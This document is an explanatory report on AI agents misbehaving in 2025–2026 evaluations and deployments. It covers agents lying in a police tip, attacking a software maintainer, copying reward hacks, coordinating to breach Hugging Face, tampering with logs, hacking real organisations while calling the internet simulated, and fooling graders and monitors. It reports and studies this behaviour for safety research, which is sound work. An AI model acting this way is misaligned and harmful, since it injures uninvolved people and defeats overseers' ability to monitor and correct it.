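Many deployed agents deal with people who have their own aims. If the login-repair agent works on a public project, someone may comment on the bug report to demand a different fix, and a customer who was logged out may write in to complain. In tests, a script or a language model usually takes their place, and a script contains only the tactics its author thought of. If the scripted customer just asks for a refund and accepts the answer, the test won't show how the agent handles a real customer, who might forge a receipt and tell friends if it works. Nobody in a scripted test can be hurt, so a grader that checks only whether the agent finished its task will miss a lie the agent told a stranger.

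Tests that run each agent alone miss failures that spread between agents. Agents that share files or messages can copy one another, so a mistake that one agent in a hundred makes alone may become common in a group. A score from a thousand isolated runs doesn't measure this spread, because no run can affect another.

### A shop with real customers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had agents run much the same business in simulation and in real life. Its simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent sets prices and orders stock by email from suppliers played by a language model. A formula calculates each day's sales from prices, the season and the weather, so the agent never talks to a customer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end of its five runs, compared with about $840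 for the one person who tried the task. In one of its bad runs, it wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in its San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran at a loss for about a month in spring 2025, in a test by Anthropic and Andon Labs. Customers could message the agent, known as Claudius, and soon talked it into handing out discount codes. It also let other customers claim the same reductions afterwards and gave some goods away. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

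Customers did not cause all of Claudius's mistakes. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and a simulation could have revealed that kind of mistake. But *Vending-Bench* uses a formula in place of customers who can haggle, so no agent in the simulation could be talked into a discount.

In a second phase later that year, the shop had newer Claude models, better records of its costs, and another agent as chief executive. It mostly stopped losing money. The chief executive was supposed to limit discounts, but it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. When reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they got it to give away nearly all its inventory, partly by showing it fake company board documents. It lost more than $1,000.

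These trials used different models from the simulation, so the difference in profit doesn't measure the effect of real customers. Anthropic's staff and the reporters also had fun trying to fool the agent, and were probably more persistent than ordinary shoppers would be. Still, a few such customers could ruin a public shop, especially if they told others what worked.

### An invented tip about a murder

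An agent can also involve strangers who never chose to deal with it. In July 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, falsely claiming that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the page did not describe a perpetrator.

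According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip arrived late on July 18. It was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police learned that it was false only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive. But the company acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Sending a false tip deletes nothing and costs no money, so a model could easily treat it as permitted. The tip can still waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person.

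The same submission would have reached no one on a sandboxed copy of the page. A grader checking whether the model had found a suitable task and completed it would probably have passed the run. Adding form submissions to the list of banned actions would prevent a repeat, but it would also block harmless ones, such as library searches. A better grader would check who would read the message and whether it was true, and it could do this with an imitation police site.

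Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other kinds of behaviour, including bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects the public, but it also means the tests no longer include real strangers.

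*AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, CNN) describes something closer to fraud than Haiku's tip, which looks like careless form-filling. During an AISI test with lowered safeguards, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the popular Python charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. According to Willison (2026), the agent used an account called crabby-rathbun to propose a small speed improvement, in response to a request labelled as a good first task for new contributors. After Shambaugh closed the proposal, the agent replied with a link to the blog post.

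404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed that he had rejected the code because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors." Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the change.

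It is harder to establish whether the agent acted on its own. Willison identified it as running on OpenClaw, the personal assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email, and considered it autonomous enough to have answered the rejection itself. But 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent", pointing out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to produce impressive behaviour. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which summarises a later post by Shambaugh, the operator described a set-up with minimal supervision. This makes it more likely that nobody ordered the attack, but the operator has an obvious reason to distance themselves from the post.

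Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

An ordinary coding test could not have exposed this behaviour, because it ends when the code passes or fails, and nobody in it can reject working code. Testers could add a scripted maintainer who rejects a correct patch for reasons unrelated to its quality. They could then let the agent continue with access to an imitation blog and read what it published, without exposing a real maintainer to the result. Thinking of this scenario beforehand is hard, because a request to speed up a charting library gives little hint that the agent's conduct towards a volunteer will matter.

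### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents can change an agent's behaviour without trying to persuade it. Vaid (2026) measured this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan for each before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

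Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Once it contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, the number of accepted cheats in the record varied:

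| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheats in view is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference to a sentence that only the teams had received, which said that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. Telling agents how their code would be checked was therefore enough to start the cheating, while putting them in a team was not.

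Testing agents one at a time can therefore badly understate the risk. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If an automatic check accepts that agent's code and the others can see it, most of them may cheat too.

Agents might copy a cheat because its acceptance seems to give permission, or because the cheat shows them working code. The experiments support both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was marked as rejected or had no label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. So even after a company catches a cheat,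 other agents may copy it if they can still read it.

Cheating also carried over to new work within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%).

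To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. In networks where the planted honest agents kept quiet, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from neighbours copying agents that had already cheated. The team experiments, which changed only what an agent saw, are better evidence that exposure causes cheating. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

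Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings that the test was faulty. With warnings, cheating in the networks was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning had much less effect once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, with 82% of agents still cheating.

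The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the models may rank differently in other settings. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most experiments. Vaid's study therefore shows how cheating can spread after it starts, but provides less evidence about how often it starts in deployed groups.

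### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents cooperated during a test that was not about cooperation. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives the agent a known weakness in a practice program, which the agent must use to obtain a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

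Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

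OpenAI states in its technical report that agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems, including credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release drove most of the activity. Investigators attributed about 5% of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the benchmark. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done with the weakness they had been told to use. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had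 not implemented that check. The agents spent days trying to fool the grader they expected, and searched Hugging Face's systems partly for clues about how it worked.

As a group, the agents did things that a single agent probably could not have done. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. A few agreed to do this only after others pressured them. For example, one recruiter argued that an agent that had already spoiled its score could help hundreds of others by giving up its run.

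Agents that reached the board joined the attack quickly. More than 90% of the 533 agents active there when the attack sped up took part, close to the 94% in Vaid's team experiment. That rate may not hold for all agents, because most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never found the board, and those that did had often already been looking for a way to cheat.

Agents could also restrain each other. One agent had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The first agent dropped the idea, but the agents continued to attack Hugging Face's computers.

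The evaluation was meant to measure each agent separately, so it was not designed to reveal any of this. A sealed test with a shared message board and a few impossible tasks could have shown how agents behave when they find one another, without exposing a real company to attack. OpenAI also had earlier signs, as agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other in May. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

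### Did the agents follow a bad task or knowingly break the rules?

Soon after the incident became public, some security experts blamed the task. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that the model "was doing what it was asked", and Alan Woodward, another cybersecurity expert, agreed. If they are right, clearer instructions and a better benchmark would do much to prevent a repeat. But clearer instructions may not be enough if the agents knew that they were going beyond what their developers wanted.

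There is good evidence that the task was flawed. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

Training had also taught the research model some unwanted behavior. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes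 that this cooperation carried over to improvised channels. An agent that reached the message board may therefore have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

The evidence on the other side comes from the instructions and from what the agents wrote as they worked. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed this limit at length and worked hard to get around it. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

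At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one.

At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' transcripts also showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% altered parts of it, only in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were mostly trying to deceive automated graders and showed little interest in hiding from people.

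According to OpenAI, the agents wanted solutions to the tasks from Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues consider information about the grader the more important motive. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, so many apparently wanted both. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or returning a favour.

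These findings have weaknesses. The investigators had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which may have made the agents look better than they were. The check on whether agents understood that they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The agents' written reasoning may also be incomplete, but they wrote it before they acted, unlike the confessions of the PocketOS and Replit agents.

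The two explanations are partly compatible. Impossible tasks and rewards for the wrong behaviour explain why so many agents looked for another way to pass. They don't support the claim that the agents did what they were asked, because the instructions ruled out other methods and some agents wrote that they knew this. The agents seem to have prioritised a passing score over following the rules, and there is little sign that harming Hugging Face was a goal in itself. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

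It also points out that the agents ran without the safeguards its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the prompt and surrounding software from its products reduced the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that customers' agents are much less likely to do the same. But before relying on this result for agents that work in groups, a tester should measure the reduction again with other agents present, including some that have already broken the rules.

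## Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that it was a real company and outside their task. In other incidents in 2026, agents broke into real organisations while writing that the internet they were using was simulated.

An agent has some reason to guess that it is in a simulation, because most of its training and testing took place on mock websites and practice networks. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 situations it has met were staged, and it now sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If it relied on that experience alone, it should put the chance that it is on the real internet at about 2%. An agent that reasoned this way in deployment would wrongly conclude that it was probably in a simulation.

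An agent's belief that its surroundings are simulated leads to harm only if the agent also infers that harm is acceptable there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes both the belief and the inference in the training of Claude Mythos 5. Some training tasks used mock websites with faults that made the intended solution impossible, and the model responded by making up data, guessing passwords or resetting other accounts. In one task it had no credit card and decided to use a colleague's, reasoning that this was a sandbox anyway.

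It was right about the sandbox. Such reasoning appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes and became rarer as training went on. Anthropic suspects that training its models so much in simulations biases them towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure, but it has not found a definite cause.

### Seven runs against real organisations

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, and a fourth in September after a wider search of its records. Each began with a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the simulated networks. In its prompts, Anthropic told the agents that they had no internet access, but did not tell them which systems were off limits. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open.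 Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as testers usually do to measure a model's full ability. Four Claude models reached real organisations in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

Four of these runs used Claude Opus 4.7. In the one Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions to attack its fictional target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data, deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

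Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise with instructions for employees to install a software package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the agent decided to publish a malicious one under that name. Publishing it took more than a thousand actions, during which the agent looked for a phone number and tried to get money to pay for one. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

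PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it appeared, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One system leaked credentials, which the agent used to enter the live database of the company that owned it. The agent thought the scanners were scripted parts of the exercise.

An internal research model lost its target, a practice machine, when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the agent reached the internet and ran tests to check whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet with a false date. It assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and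 stopped.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. It tried seven more times. In the same run, it got into an outside organisation's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

Only Mythos 5 and the research model claimed that the internet was simulated. The early Opus 4.6 never did, though it described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps. Both Opus models wrongly assumed they were allowed to attack anything they could reach. OpenAI's models have made the same mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that they also got internet access by accident in an Irregular test and broke into a real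 website that shared its name with a fictional company.

### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

A single run can't show what would have stopped an agent, so Anthropic used resampling. It re-ran a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with one piece of evidence changed. If the model acts differently after the change, the evidence probably mattered. For runs of several steps, another Claude model wrote simulated tool outputs, so nothing reached the internet.

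For Opus 4.7, Anthropic returned to the period of the attack on the real company and compared four versions of the transcript:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, get past a login or scan the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
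| An explicit note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as expected, since the agent had already concluded that it was real and still treated it as a permitted target. The notice led the agent to stop in most runs, and nearly all the runs that continued were limited to reading. The totals in the last column therefore overstate how often the agent attacked. Even in unmodified runs, most of its contact with the company was reading, although some of what it read was users' data.

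Opus 4.7 could also work out that it lacked permission, but in the resampled runs its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. When researchers interrupted and asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

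Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to the malicious package, the researchers edited the tools' output to look more like the real internet. With the edit, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the edit. In one run it wrote that this looked like the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

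The researchers then added a line stating that the server was a live machine on the public internet. After reading it, the agent never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of runs, though, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead, still intending to carry out the same plan.

A reminder of the task's limits worked well only while it was fresh. In another test, a message told the agent to deal only with systems named in its task:

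| Model's turns between the reminder and the next action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |

Compaction probably removed the instruction in the case of Summer Yue's inbox. Here the instruction was still in the context window, but three turns of the agent's own work weakened its effect. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. A test that states the limits just before the agent has a chance to break them will therefore make the agent look more obedient than it would be an hour into a job.

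When Anthropic re-ran the research model from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The model had seemed to behave best because it stopped without prompting at that point in the original run. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. The chance is lower if an agent that fails to stop at first tends to keep going. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

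Giving this model a command to end a broken task, and promising no penalty for using it, helped a great deal. In runs that started at the point where its target disappeared, the model always gave up within four turns. In runs that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, so a working command might have prevented that incident.

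All these rates depend on where the re-runs begin. A model that starts from a long record of harmful steps may continue partly because that record makes continuing the natural next step. Language models graded the results, so comparisons between versions of a transcript are more reliable than any single percentage.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) mostly blamed the setup, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been following an instruction to attack and believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they found was simulated. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so realistic details were weak evidence that a target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the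 newest of the three covered, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

By August 31 Anthropic was also blaming the models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company describing "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The September assessment identified the alignment issues as biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

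The resampling results were one reason for the change. Mythos 5's attack rate hardly changed once it wrote that the internet might be real. If it had attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, the rate should have fallen. The resampling also showed that the research model's decision to stop, which had looked like progress in July, was an unlikely outcome.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent followed only about 1% of its actions with a clear statement that the system was real. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was debating the question. These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than they look because the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet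 access. An agent that trusts its instructions has a reason to read the same certificate or web page differently.

The change in Mythos 5's answers during the run is harder to explain as an honest mistake. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package was published. By then the agent had put much more work into the plan, while the false statement in the prompt had been there from the start and the evidence that the internet was real had only grown.

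Challenging the agent did not help much. After it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, the researcher asked why it was continuing, and it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% and went on. When Mythos 5 admitted a possibility of harm and had to explain why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its plans in 7%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, up from 13%, when told that its operators would not read the reply.

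Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into text. The translation suggested that the agent's surroundings were real at 19% of the actions where the agent called them simulated. But the tool can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence. None of the methods showed that the agent was aware of being dishonest.

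The two readings are partly compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the connection had been closed as intended. The July reading also fits Opus 4.7 fairly well, because a notice forbidding access stopped most of its contact with the company. It fits Mythos 5 poorly, because clearer instructions would probably have helped but not reliably, since the agent disregarded a reminder in most runs after just three turns of work.

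An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the software that watches for misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in this run, because the agent's remarks about a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When the agent's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

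An outside investigation by METR may settle some of these questions. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also by METR, is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, and METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report drew only on that report.

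### The UK institute's incident

In the incident that AISI discovered on July 28, 2026, it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. The filters against hacking were off, as in Anthropic's tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

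In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project run by someone with no connection to the test. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When another person questioned it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

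In Anthropic's four incidents, agents worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. In this case, an agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

Faulty instructions contributed to the problem in some runs, where the prompt ruled out a network that the agent needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten such runs. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

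The agent had described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much that mattered. They took the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious code and had the harness compact it into a summary. They then edited the summary to add facts showing that the maintainer was a real person, or that the agent was on the real internet. Starting from each edited summary, they let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool replies, and also asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the task.

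With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Of the six other models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also attacked frequently under conditions in which they said that doing so would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

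A safety test that consists of questions can therefore miss the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not examine the training to check. The models often attacked without any explicit reasoning about harm, which appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model.

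When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often poor. For example, it took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use coding assistants have such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest mistakes should sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so this is fairly good evidence that the reasoning was biased.

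### Why did newer models do better?

Anthropic and AISI both published their analyses of this incident on October 23, 2026. Both found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared and that newer models showed less of the behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised a test.

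Anthropic bases its case for training partly on an experiment it described in September. It prepared some training tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these tasks and another without them. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

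It later restarted Mythos 5's training from a midpoint with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 worst, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. The two versions of Mythos 5 shared a starting point, so the difference between them is good evidence that training affects biased reasoning.

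Replays of the incidents gave mixed results. When Anthropic put models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the malicious package, Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every run and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But most of the older models declined in more than half of the runs, so comparing only with Mythos 5 exaggerates the progress. On the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Each replay covered a single turn of a run that another model had begun.

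AISI's doubt comes from what the models wrote. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5 wrote more often than earlier Claude models that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. When a model wrote this, it generally did not attack. The researchers also found that recent Anthropic models showed more awareness of being tested in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. They therefore think this awareness may explain part of Opus 5.5's improvement.

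Both explanations can be true, and the published evidence doesn't separate them. Anthropic measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, where a model that had become better at spotting tests would also get a better score. A model that suspects a test may feel free to attack because it thinks nothing is real, or it may hold back because it thinks someone is checking its behavior. In Anthropic's simulated replications, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake, so the same models can show both effects.

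### Models that behave better because they suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. This belief undermines a test when it changes the model's behavior. How much it undermines the test depends on how the model's suspicions differ between the test and deployment, and on what the model does when it suspects a test.

Suppose two agents each suspect a test in 95% of evaluation runs and 5% of deployment runs. This is roughly how well GPT-5.2 told tests from real use in OpenAI's study of simulated deployment. The first agent is cautious when it suspects a test, and does harm in 1% of those runs and 20% of the others. The second is reckless when it suspects a test, because it thinks nothing in a test matters, and does harm in 20% of those runs and 1% of the others.

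| | Harm rate in the test | Harm rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is careful when it suspects a test | 2% | 19% |
| Agent that is reckless when it suspects a test | 19% | 2% |

A company that chose between the two agents by test results would pick the one that does about ten times as much harm in deployment. The reckless agent's test score makes it look far worse than it is, but about half of the harm it does in deployment comes from the 5% of runs in which it mistakes reality for a test, as Mythos 5 did.

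A tester could try to correct the first agent's score by counting only the runs in which it had no suspicions, but a test of 1,000 runs would have about 50 of these. The tester would also have to identify those runs, and models don't write down everything that influences them. An Anthropic report argued that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In October 2025, METR questioned whether this applied to simple reasoning, including the thought that the model was in an evaluation. That suspicion takes little reasoning, so a model could act on it without mentioning it.

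Testers can instead make the test harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. The researchers built the test so that its transcripts resembled real use. They report that none of the four models they tested could reliably tell the two apart, and they found no confirmed sabotage. This makes it less likely that the models behaved well only because they had recognised the test, although they may still have recognised it in some runs.

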